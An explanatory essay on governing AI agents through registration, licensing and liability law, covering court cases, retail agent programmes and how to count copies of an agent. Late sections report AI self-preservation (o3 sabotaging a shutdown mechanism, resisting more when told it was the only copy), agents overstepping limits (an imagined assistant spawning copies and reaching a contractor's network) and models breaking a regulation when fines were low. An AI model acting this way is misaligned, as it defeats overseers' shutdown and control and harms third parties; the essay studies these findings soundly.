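# Admitting AI agents to economic life: work authorisation, company registration and professional licensing as models

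## The entry requirements behind ordinary markets

An entry requirement is a legal condition that a person or organisation must meet before taking part in an activity. Companies register before they trade, employees need the legal right to work in the country, and doctors need a licence. Legislatures wrote nearly all of these conditions for people and the organisations they run, but software has begun to do some of the same things. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and acts on it with tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. Several proposals for governing these agents would put them through versions of the same checks. Whether that could work depends a good deal on what the checks do for people and firms.

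### A shop, an employee and a doctor

Suppose a woman in the United States opens a small furniture shop. She first registers a company with the secretary of state, the official who keeps a state's register of businesses. According to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, she must provide a unique legal name, a physical address and the name of a person whom others can sue if the business breaks the rules. (The person a company names to receive legal papers is its registered agent, a term much older than AI.) Next she opens a bank account. The bank must check that the company is properly registered, and *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) notes that it faces penalties if it doesn't. She registers with the tax authority to collect sales tax. She also registers the delivery van, which carries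 a unique identification number. If she borrows against her stock of tables, the lender can record its claim in a public registry so that a second lender doesn't unknowingly accept the same tables as security.

Then she hires an assistant. He shows identification and gives a social security number, and she must check that he can legally work in the country or, again, face a penalty. A month later she hurts her back moving a wardrobe and sees a doctor, who needs a licence to treat her legally.

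She will probably not ask to see that licence, and her customers will not look up her company before buying a chair. They all rely on checks that somebody else made, often years earlier, which is mostly why the system goes unnoticed while it works.

The system as a whole is called legal infrastructure, meaning the institutions and procedures, such as registers, courts and identity systems, through which a society makes and applies its legal rules. Hadfield distinguishes it from the substance of the rules. For example, a rule that a shop must refund the price of a broken chair is substance, while the register where the buyer finds out whom to sue and the court that hears the claim are infrastructure. Without them, the refund rule would be of little use.

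Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call the legal recognition of people "easy to take for granted", by which they mean identity itself as well as permits. In their account, legal identity developed alongside trade and cities, once people no longer dealt mainly with locals they knew. A villager who bought a bad chair knew where the carpenter lived, but a city of strangers needs a substitute for that knowledge. Private businesses need it as much as the state does. Their example is a credit rating agency, which could not function unless each record belonged to one legally identifiable borrower. Firms must also register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and neither side has much reason to sign a contract that the courts won't enforce.

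### How states came to keep registers

The first registers served rulers more than customers. Hadfield uses the scholar James Scott's term "legibility" for a state's ability to see who its people are, what they hold and what they owe. From the 4th century BCE, the Qin dynasty in China imposed legal surnames on its population for taxation, forced labour and conscription. England and other European jurisdictions did the same a thousand years or more later, and colonial powers then imposed surnames on the peoples they ruled. Official maps made land legible by showing fixed plots, each with someone responsible for the tax on it, where there had previously been overlapping uses that only the neighbours understood.

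In ancient Athens, registration brought rights as well as burdens. A man counted as a citizen if he was the legitimate son of two Athenian parents and had registered in his father's village unit. Hadfield and Koh point out that only citizens could own land or go to court to enforce a contract. A skilled foreign merchant could therefore trade in the city but had no legal means to make a debtor pay.

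Commerce added its own registers. Medieval rulers granted guilds, by charter or decree, the exclusive right to practise particular trades, and colonial powers later chartered the first companies for overseas trade and exploration. Guilds and companies kept lists of their members and owners. According to Hadfield, these lists were used to control who could enter a trade and to divide the proceeds between the members and the ruler, who received taxes and political support.

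Product registration came later. In the United States, separate agencies register cars, medical devices, pesticides and individual offerings of securities.

Many of these records came to serve more than their original purpose. Land records first told tax authorities who held which land, and banks now rely on them to lend against it. The rolls of lawyers, doctors and stockbrokers began as a way to control entry and later became a means of discipline, since a professional who violates the standards can lose the right to practise. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) worried about this kind of expansion. He saw even the mildest register as a first step towards a society where everyone carries an identity card and tells the authorities what they plan to do before they do it.

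### Registration, certification, licence

Friedman's chapter on occupations also gives the clearest ranking of entry requirements by strength. The weakest is registration, which requires people who engage in an activity to put their names on an official list, perhaps for a fee. There is no test of quality, and the keeper of the list must accept anyone willing to sign.

With certification, a government agency confirms that a person has a certain skill, but people without the certificate may still do the same work. Friedman gave the example of accountancy. In most American states at the time, anyone could be an accountant, but only those who had passed a particular examination could call themselves certified public accountants.

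A licence is permission to do work that is unlawful without it. Applicants must demonstrate competence, or at least pass tests that are supposed to measure it, and anyone who practises without a licence risks a fine or jail.

Occupations can move from one level to another. Friedman observed that many states were reserving more and more tasks for certified public accountants, and for those tasks the certificate had become a licence. Writers also use the terms differently. Hadfield uses "registration" for any requirement to be known to a government agency before taking part legally, which includes the requirements for doctors and lawyers. On Friedman's definitions those professions are licensed, because people must pass a test before they are listed.

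Work authorisation, the legal permission to be employed in a country, depends on a person's status rather than their competence. Citizens have it from birth even if they have no skills, while a brilliant foreign engineer may lack it. It is also checked differently from a professional licence. A medical board examines doctors itself, but employers check work authorisation, and the state mostly just issues the documents and punishes employers who do not look at them. Athenian citizenship was a similar kind of permission, since it depended on parentage and registration rather than on how well a man could farm or trade.

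### What the requirements are for

Registration mainly makes people easy to find. Friedman's example is a taxi driver who picks up a passenger at night and could easily rob him. If every driver is on a list and every cab displays a number, the victim only has to remember the number to identify the driver. Registration doesn't require anyone to judge whether the driver is honest or can drive. Friedman also accepted it as an aid to tax collection and to other public aims, such as knowing which shops sell firearms.

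Certification informs buyers, but Friedman doubted that the state could add much to what private institutions already do. Private bodies test products and put their seals on them, universities certify their graduates, and department stores risk their reputations on what they sell. He conceded that private certifiers may supply less information than people would willingly pay for, because someone who sells information about which plumbers are good cannot stop customers from passing it on for free.

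Licensing keeps unfit practitioners out of an occupation. The argument for it that Friedman took most seriously is that it protects third parties, since an incompetent physician may start an epidemic among people who never chose him. The more common argument is that ordinary people cannot judge a doctor or a plumber and need protection from their own ignorance. Friedman answered that certification would give customers the information they lack, and that those who still prefer someone uncertified should be free to choose them. This answer is persuasive for accountants and barbers. It is weaker when customers cannot use the information, as with an unconscious patient brought in by ambulance, and it does not address harm to third parties.

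Licences also protect the people who already hold them, and Friedman thought this was usually why they exist. Barbers care a great deal about the rules of barbering, but their customers spend little of their income on haircuts and won't go to the legislature to testify about them. So the demand for licensing comes from the trade, and the trade then runs it. Friedman quotes the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found that three quarters of American licensing boards consisted entirely of licensed practitioners of the occupation. Gellhorn also recorded what applicants could be required to do. Texas made would-be pharmacists swear that they were not communists. None of the eighteen states in a 1929 study required barbers to have graduated from a barber college, but by the time Gellhorn wrote, states typically required at least a thousand hours of instruction in theoretical subjects, followed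 by an apprenticeship.

Insiders can exploit certification less than licensing, because clients can go to uncertified accountants if certified ones raise their fees too far. Licensing removes that option by barring unlicensed accountants from doing the work.

*Economics of Occupational Licensing*, a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, supports Friedman's suspicion. It reports that Illinois had about 45,500 licensed beauty culturists and 15,000 licensed physicians and surgeons in 1958. It describes the evidence that officials ran the licensing laws to raise practitioners' incomes as "convincing", though informal, and says that complaints about unlicensed practice did not come from consumers. According to Lehigh University, about 5 percent of the American labour force needed a licence in Friedman's time, and more than half a century later 30 percent did. The rise fits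 Friedman's prediction that trades would keep pressing for more licensing, but it does not prove it, since some of the increase could have come from growth in jobs, such as nursing, that already required a licence.

### Checking before and suing after

All these conditions apply before anything has gone wrong. The law's other main instrument, liability, applies afterwards. If a chair collapses, the buyer can sue the shop, and the prospect of paying damages gives the shop a reason to sell sturdier chairs. Liability has the advantage of leaving harmless people alone, whereas every applicant must spend time and money to meet an entry requirement, including those who would never have hurt anyone.

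But liability requires a defendant whom the victim can find and who can pay. Tracing a wrongdoer is often expensive and difficult, and Hadfield concludes that a rule that costs more to enforce is enforced less often and deters less. Liability usually also requires fault, so courts ask what a person should have foreseen or could reasonably have prevented. Even strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages without having been careless, has limits. Hadfield and Koh mention the exceptions for harm caused by consumers' unforeseeable behaviour.

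Entry requirements are only partly an alternative to lawsuits. The company register exists largely so that lawsuits can work, since it gives victims the name and address of the company they want to sue. Licences are closer to a real alternative, and the case for them is strongest where a lawsuit would come too late to help. If a doctor started an epidemic, for example, damages would not undo it, and the doctor could never pay them.

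### AI agents, principals and counterparties

Two more terms come from the law of representation. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, and the counterparty is whoever the agent deals with on the other side of the transaction. When an estate agent sells a house, the owner is the principal and the buyer is the counterparty.

AI agents now act between buyer and seller in some retail purchases. Under an arrangement that the American retailer Walmart announced on 21 October 2026, a shopper (the principal) can let an outside assistant, such as Meta's AI agent Muse, launched in September, buy from Walmart (the counterparty), according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). The shopper first registers the assistant as a separate profile inside her Walmart account. She can require her approval for every order, or let the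 agent buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, and she can delete the profile at any time. The agent's purchases are listed separately from hers. Walmart likened the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that the agent never sees her card details.

Purchases by AI agents are still rare. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. The agents also make mistakes. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15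 shopping trips, and only 57 percent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents failed to ask the shopper the right questions. Only 23 percent of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them.

Walmart's profiles resemble registration in Friedman's sense, because they list each agent by name, with a person behind the name, and don't test whether the agent shops well. But a shop keeps this list for its own purposes. Hadfield argues that the public infrastructure behind human buyers and sellers has no counterpart yet for AI agents. Each retailer therefore decides for itself which agents to admit. Amazon blocked Muse in September, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate its conditions of use, so the same agent acting for the same shopper can buy a lamp from one store but not from another. Home Depot will admit agents that identify themselves and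 the customer they act for, and in late October it was still discussing with Meta how Muse should do that.

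## The argument for an entry requirement, and the reply from existing law

Walmart knows whose AI agents are using its online shop, because each shopper lists her own. A supplier who gets an order by email has no such list, and neither does a customer who buys a table from an unfamiliar website. In her 2024 article, Hadfield complains that the law doesn't provide one. Workers and companies have to identify themselves before they start work or trade, but AI agents, she writes, "can set up shop wherever and whenever they like". She expects that people harmed by agents will often struggle to find anyone to sue, and she wants agents to register before they trade.

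The usual reply is that somebody launched the agent and is already responsible for it under existing law. Which side is right depends a good deal on who the principal is.

### Why a wronged customer may have nobody to sue

Hadfield takes her test case from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, who imagined telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. In her 2026 paper, Hadfield writes that the agent might have to research the market, sign supply contracts, arrange warehouses and insurance, set prices and perhaps hire people for particular tasks. Any of these steps could leave someone with a grievance, such as an unpaid supplier.

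If the agent sells tables and a customer pays a deposit for one that never arrives, the customer first has to find the principal, who may have launched the agent months earlier. The agent may also have created other agents to do some of the selling, which adds another link between the customer and the principal. The principal may have disclosed his name at every step, but Hadfield knew of no specific rule that required him to. She allows that lawyers might find such a duty in existing law, and expects scammers and "aggressive entrepreneurs" to look for loopholes in the meantime.

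Even if the customer knows the defendant's name, she may not be able to sue him. She must deliver legal papers to him at a proper address, and the court must have jurisdiction over him, which often depends on where he lives. Unlike a registered company, an unregistered agent gives her no address and nobody to receive the papers.

Suppose she does find him. He can answer that he gave the software a general instruction and it did something nobody would have expected. Hadfield predicts that courts will have "a very hard time" holding principals responsible for everything their agents do, since liability usually requires fault. Hadfield and Koh add that, under the law on human agents, a principal is liable only for acts within the agent's authority. The limits of that authority are hard to identify when the instruction was "go make $1 million", and the principal may have no reliable technical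 way to set them.

A legislature could abolish these excuses by making principals strictly liable for whatever their agents do. Hadfield argues in the 2026 paper that this would still require registration, because strict liability reduces what a customer must prove against a defendant but does not help the customer identify one. Hadfield would therefore put a responsible person's name on a public register and, if agents become independent enough, perhaps let people sue the agent itself.

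Much of this was a forecast. As Hadfield noted, the agents of mid-2025 needed constant supervision, and OpenAI's Operator could not buy groceries until the user typed in a name and card details. Walmart shoppers can now let an agent buy things on its own, but Walmart still knows whose agent it is, so Hadfield's argument is not about today's best-documented retail agents.

### How hidden principals weaken deterrence

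Sellers who are harder to trace also have less reason to be careful, because what matters to them is the expected liability:

expected liability = chance that the victim finds the seller × chance that the court then holds the seller liable × damages

Suppose a trader has a batch of tables to sell, and testing the joints would cost $2,000. If the trader skips the test, one table will collapse and injure a buyer, and the damages will be $10,000. Testing is worthwhile for everyone taken together, since it prevents a loss five times its cost.

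| Who sells the tables | Chance that the victim finds the trader | Chance that the court then holds the trader liable | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registered shop | 90% | 80% | $7,200 |
| An AI agent with a hidden principal | 20% | 80% | $1,600 |
| The same agent, where the principal can also argue that the harm was unforeseeable | 20% | 40% | $800 |

A trader who cares only about money will test the tables if the expected liability is above $2,000. The registered shop tests them and the trader behind the AI agent doesn't, even though the table and the injury are the same.

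Courts could give the hidden trader the same expected liability as the shop by awarding $45,000 instead of $10,000, but this works only if the trader has $45,000. At these odds, a trader with $5,000 to lose has an expected liability of at most $800, whatever the court awards. If victims could find that trader as easily as they find the shop, the figure would be $3,600, and testing would again save the trader money.

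The chance of finding the trader also depends on how much a victim will spend on the search. Someone who lost a $400 deposit has little reason to pay an investigator $1,000 to recover it. A trader could take such deposits from a thousand people and never face a lawsuit, unless a regulator or a class action combined the claims.

AI agents won't necessarily make tracing harder. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activities automatically and in detail, which human employees don't do. If victims could get those records, tracing might become easier than it is with human sellers. But the principal or the developer will usually hold the records, and the victim has to know who that is before she can ask for them.

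### The reply from contract and injury law

American law dealt with automated transactions well before current AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, has been adopted by every US state except New York. It defines an electronic agent as, roughly, a program that someone uses to start or respond to transactions without a human reviewing each one. Under section 14, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. E-SIGN, a federal statute from 2000, likewise prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

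UETA's official comments treat these programs as tools and make whoever uses a tool responsible for the results. They also say that programs may one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and that courts may then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law from 2006, takes a similar view. It describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. This helps the customer. A principal can sometimes escape a contract by showing that a human agent exceeded his authority, but he can't use that defence for a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed. If a trader's software agrees to sell a table for $350, the trader is bound by that price, subject to the ordinary rules about obvious mistakes.

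Contract law also avoids much of the problem with foreseeability. A seller who promises a table and doesn't deliver it normally owes damages even if nobody was careless. So the principal in Hadfield's example gains little by saying that the software surprised him. Many of the disputes that trading agents cause will probably be of this kind, over undelivered goods or unpaid bills.

Foreseeability matters more when someone gets hurt, because the victim must usually prove negligence. But courts generally require only that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about. Someone who has read about the failures in Visa's trial of shopping agents and gives an agent a bank account anyway can hardly call a bad order unforeseeable. The unpredictability of AI agents therefore counts against their principals, and more so as people learn about it. The point is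 weaker for very strange behaviour. If an agent told to sell tables started threatening the suppliers, a court might well accept that the principal could not have foreseen it.

A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still offer evidence about what was foreseeable, so Hadfield's worry still applies there, but more narrowly.

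European law assigns some duties according to what a company does with an AI system. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a business takes on the duties of a provider (normally the system's developer) if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A furniture chain would meet the last condition if it turned a general assistant into a tool for screening job applicants. The article is less help to the customer with no table, because selling furniture is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, took a similar position on data protection, saying that an agent's autonomy does not excuse the organisation that uses it.

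### The Ninth Circuit and Perplexity's shopping assistant

An American appeals court has also focused on the user rather than the software, though on a narrow question. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. A district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August.

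According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The opinion, excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), explains that when a user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The judges found that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently".

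The judges had not found the question easy at the hearing in June. Stockopedia reports that Judge Eric Tung suggested another view, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker remarked that the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

The decision supports the reply to Hadfield in one respect, since the court treated the act as the user's even though software carried it out. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warns users in its headline that an AI agent can't violate hacking law, "But You Might."

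The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no broader principles about AI agents or about liability in other legal contexts, according to Retail Insight Network. The case went back to the district court. On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) records that the court left the ruling in place in September. An agent that worked for days on its developer's servers, with no user at a browser, would present different facts. The court also didn't have to decide who pays when an agent breaks a contract or injures someone. It didn't have to deal with a missing principal either, because the users were Amazon's customers.

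### Where agency law strains

The view of AI agents as tools may not last. The *Restatement* adopts it only "at present", and Kolt notes that it cites a single article in support and ignores earlier scholars who disagreed, some of whom thought that software with real discretion should count as an agent in the legal sense. Kolt mentions a possible compromise, a sliding scale on which the case for applying agency law gets stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

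That could leave victims worse off. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's observation that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. Under that rule, a principal is less liable for a more autonomous agent, and people could avoid liability by not controlling their software. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman similarly complains that agency law stops being useful just when AI's autonomy becomes most troublesome. A court that treated a simple shopping program as a tool and a very capable agent as an employee would make it easier to escape responsibility for the more dangerous of the two.

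Agency law does protect outsiders through a rule called apparent authority. If a shop owner introduces someone to customers as the manager, the owner is bound by the deals a manager would ordinarily make, even if he privately told the manager not to make them. But the customer must be relying on something the principal (here, the owner) said or did, so the rule does not protect a customer who has never heard of the principal.

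Human agents also have their own reasons to behave. An estate agent who cheats a buyer can lose money, a licence and a reputation, and may go to jail. Kolt argues that software does not, by default, value money or freedom, so threatening it with a fine or prison may achieve nothing. Programming an agent to care about its own money could backfire by giving it interests that conflict with its principal's. The law can therefore threaten both a human agent and the principal, but only the people behind an AI agent.

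Several parties may be responsible for the harm, and each can blame the others. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who was best able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Often that would be the developer, which has the safety test results and can change the design. This would help a customer whose seller can't pay. It would help less if the principal had downloaded a model and modified it on his own computer, because the developer might then have no control over the agent and not know who was running it.

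Kolt uses agency law mainly as a source of ideas, and doesn't claim that courts should simply apply it to AI agents. He doubts that one of those ideas, the foreseeability limit, suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. A legislature could remove the limit for AI agents. That would deal with Hadfield's second problem, that the principal can escape liability, but the first problem, finding the principal, would remain.

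### The principals that existing law can't reach

The reply works well when the customer knows who the principal is and the principal can pay. This is true for Walmart's shoppers, and for the customers of an established company that sells through its own AI agent. Strange behaviour and the division of blame will produce hard cases, but courts have plenty of experience with both. A new entry requirement would put costs on these principals and add little protection for the people who deal with them.

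Existing law works badly when nobody can find the principal. E-SIGN enforces an agent's contract only against a person to whom the agent's action is attributable, and the customer with no table doesn't know who that is. American courts sometimes allow a suit against an unnamed defendant and order a website or payment company to identify the defendant, but this takes time and lawyers and is rarely worth it for a $400 deposit. Hadfield's argument is strongest here. A register would give the customer a name and an address, but only if the seller had joined it, and a swindler would prefer not to.

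A register would not help the customer if the principal is insolvent, because she may know exactly who he is and still get nothing. She would need a rule requiring him to hold assets or insurance, which is closer to a licence condition than to simple registration.

A principal may live abroad, out of the court's reach, or may have died and left the agent trading on a prepaid server. A register could help with a foreign principal if it required a local person to accept legal papers. If the principal has died, stopping the agent is more urgent.

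Hadfield, Koh and Kolt do not estimate how many AI agents have principals like these. They argue from an analogy with workers and companies and from a forecast of how agents will develop, so the size of the gap today is hard to judge. The gap is also not unique to AI, since fraudsters were opening fake web shops under false names long before they had agents to run them. AI agents probably reduce the effort involved, because one person can now run many such shops at once.

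## Deciding what counts as one agent

One swindler can use AI agents to run a thousand fake shops because software is easy to copy. If the law required those agents to register, the registrar would have to decide whether to make one entry or a thousand. This is the problem of individuation, or deciding what counts as one AI agent when people can copy, split and merge software.

This problem rarely arises when registering people, because each person has one body from birth to death. A company has no body, but the law clearly defines when it begins and ends. It exists from when the registrar accepts its papers until it dissolves, even if all of its owners and staff change in the meantime.

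Software has no clear boundary that marks out a single agent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* points out that a single conversation with an AI system can move between data centres, or even continents, partway through a sentence. Whoever runs an agent can copy it instantly, and the copies may then develop differently or disappear within seconds.

### What a register could list

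A register could list the model, meaning the trained numbers (weights) that produce the system's behaviour, though millions of people may use one model at once. It could list each instance, meaning one running copy at work on one task. It could list the model together with its instructions, tools and memory, since the same model can sell tables for one user and review contracts for another. Finally, it could list the account from which a user launches agents, or the principal who owns the account.

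A shopper's profile for an assistant at Walmart covers every instance of that assistant, even if it starts twenty to compare sofas. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would treat the model as the agent instead. After a serious offence, nobody could use that model anywhere for a set number of years, and the ban would extend to models descended from it unless they were far safer and clearly different. The post concedes that somebody would have to draw the boundaries of a model family arbitrarily.

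The rules for vehicles use more than one unit, because the right one depends on what the authorities want to do with it. A van's identification number helps the police find its owner after a crash, but a manufacturer that discovers faulty brakes recalls every van of that type.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an imaginary case from 2030. A man lets his AI assistant, a version of Anthropic's Claude, speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap agents based on Qwen, an open-source Chinese model, to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist. According to the log, a particular build of Claude approved the connection, but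 nobody admits to having run it.

The paper separates two questions that an investigator might ask. One concerns thin identity, which connects an act to a human principal. Thin identity resembles the rules that require banks to identify their customers, and it lets a court start asking whether that person was careless or dishonest. People will often try to prevent this connection, and starting another instance of an agent under a false description is far easier than stealing a human identity.

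Thick identity distinguishes the agents themselves. It requires sorting the models, copies and helpers into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that did wrong.

Thin identity already provides a human to sue, but Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs thick identity too. Their example is a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Walmart should pay if it ordered the killings or could easily have prevented them, but usually it couldn't have known. The employee knew his plans and could easily have stopped, so the law needs some power over him as well. They think AI agents will often be in the employee's position, because even a careful principal can't foresee every decision an agent makes, and watching them all would use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

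A penalty on the agent must then reach the right agent, which the paper illustrates with identical twins. Whenever Anna or Betty misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law must treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what they both want. Anna will then gladly confess to Betty's offences and hand Betty her savings before a court can seize them. Here the law must treat the twins as one agent and punish both. (The authors mention a real Brazilian case in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins had fathered a child, and a court ordered both to pay support.)

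So thick identity depends on goals, which are hard to observe in software. Agents built on different companies' models can work towards the same end, while two copies of one model can compete. An agent can also change piece by piece, with new weights one month and new instructions the next, until nothing of the original remains. Engineers can read all of a model's weights without understanding what they mean, and behaviour is an unreliable guide because two copies may act alike while pursuing different goals. The paper doesn't claim to have a test that would settle such cases. It proposes avoiding the question with the A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run.

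### Whether agents respond to penalties

The case for thick identity also assumes that penalties change what agents do. Arbel and colleagues argue that this follows from what makes agents useful, which is their ability to work around obstacles. An agent tries another tool when one is blocked and moves its work elsewhere when a computer is slow, and it would plan around a fine in the same way. Arbel and colleagues also built an online simulation in which language models adjust their choices as the legal payoffs change.

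Independent experiments have had more mixed results. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to choose a supplier of toner cartridges for a company. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time when it was told the rule with no mention of a fine. It obeyed 34 percent of the time when it was also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and every time when it was told that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B obeyed every time in the first two cases.

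Gemini responded to an incentive, but the company, not Gemini, would have paid the fine. An agent that calculates on its principal's behalf can be influenced by incentives on the principal, and thin identity is enough for that.

Penalising the agent itself has worked less well. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town whose residents were all agents based on xAI's model Grok. Agents could lose points for committing crimes, but the median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the 57 penalties. Its instructions told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The other agents committed fewer crimes when every reported crime was certain to be proved (11, against 28 when proof depended on witnesses), but their instructions also told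 them about this certainty, which alone may have changed their behaviour. The researchers had a stake in the outcome because they had designed a system that blocks crimes in advance.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. The chance to punish others raised last-round contributions by about twelve tokens among humans, but contributions fell slightly among AI agents. *Law in Silico* (2025), by contrast, reports that simulated crime declined as the stated punishment became harsher, but its models were playing the residents of a real country, so they may only have reproduced what they had learned about people.

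All of this is consistent with the view of Arbel and colleagues, who expect a penalty to work only if it obstructs the agent's goal. Losing points did not obstruct a goal of causing conflict. But a court would therefore have to know an agent's goal before it could choose a penalty, and outsiders have trouble seeing that goal.

Shutdown experiments also provide some evidence of how models treat their own copies. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the researchers added a sentence saying the computer held the only copy of the model, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. If so, deleting one copy out of a thousand would be a weak punishment. But the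 inference rests on one added sentence, whose dramatic wording may have suggested to the models that resistance was expected.

### A thousand copies and one fraud

Suppose a trader runs 1,000 copies of a sales agent from one account. He alters the instructions for three of them, telling them to collect as much money in deposits as they can. One of the three then takes $400 deposits for tables that don't exist. The consequences depend on what the register counts as one agent.

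| What the register lists | Who or what is registered | Who or what loses permission | What the other 999 copies may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model, in one entry by its developer | The model, for all users | Nothing, and other people's agents built on it must stop too |
| The instance | Each of the 1,000 copies | The copy that committed the fraud | All continue, including the other two altered copies |
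| The model with its instructions, tools and memory | The original version and the altered one | The altered version | 997 continue and two stop |
| The account | The trader's account | The account | Nothing, until the trader opens another account |
| The principal | The trader | The trader | Nothing, if the trader is banned from using agents; if he is only fined, all continue |

Listing instances gives the most precise sanction, but it is the least useful because the trader can replace the lost copy in seconds. Banning the model would stop thousands of businesses that had nothing to do with his tables. A ban would make sense only if the fault lay in the model's training, because then the 997 unaltered copies might start inventing tables too.

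The third row seems to fit this fraud best, since the altered instruction caused it. But each copy also remembers its own customers, so after a morning's work there are, strictly speaking, 1,000 different versions. The registrar would need a rule about which differences make a copy a separate agent. If only new instructions counted, a trader could evade the rule by putting the instruction in the copy's memory.

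Sanctions on the account or the trader are harder to dodge if whoever opens accounts checks identities, but they also affect more bystanders. Customers who ordered tables from the 997 honest copies might never get them if every copy had to stop at once. A court could avoid this by fining the trader and letting the honest copies complete their orders.

Thick identity would also require finding out what each of the three altered copies was trying to achieve. Some goals are achieved only if a particular agent achieves them. Arbel and colleagues compare this to climbing Kilimanjaro, where a friend's success is no substitute for one's own. If each altered copy tries to maximise its own deposits, a penalty could be aimed at the one that cheated. If all three work towards a common total, they resemble the twins who share everything, and the other two can carry on after one is penalised. The registrar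 might not be able to tell from the instruction which of these goals the model had adopted.

### Boundaries that the law invents

In 2024, Hadfield conceded that a register would raise "thorny questions" about what counts as a distinct instance, since software can be in several places at once, or vanish and reconstitute itself. But she thought these questions could be answered, because the law routinely creates artificial boundaries. It prevents businesses from registering a name that another already holds, protects trademarks from copying, and requires companies to formally dissolve before they disappear.

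Arbitrary numbering is a good answer for thin identity, which only requires tracing an agent's actions to its owner. A number plate can identify a van's owner after an accident without a theory of what makes it the same van after a new engine. A number for each agent, or for each thousand agents, could also identify the owner.

These examples depend on somebody having a reason to respect the boundary. A trademark owner sues people who copy the mark because the copies hurt the owner's business, but the person best placed to copy an agent is usually its principal, who gains from having more of them. Dissolution works because a company normally has to deal with its creditors first, whereas a trader can delete a sales agent while forty customers are still waiting for their tables. A legislature would therefore have to attach consequences to ignoring its boundaries, for example by making the principal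 liable for every unregistered copy and for any orders that a deleted agent leaves unfilled.

Invented boundaries don't provide thick identity. Even if Anna and Betty had separate passports, punishing one would not deter a pair who share everything.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) return to the question in their account of an August 2026 workshop, where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators discussed infrastructure for AI agents. They want identifiers to keep track of an agent's genealogy and permissions through copying, splitting and merging, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. In the workshop's design, a registry gives each agent a pseudonymous identifier, which the registry can trace to a principal when necessary. A separate profile lists details such as the agent's models, provider and permissions. This design would lead the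 cheated customer to the trader, but not necessarily to the three copies he had altered, because all 1,000 could have the same model, provider and permissions.

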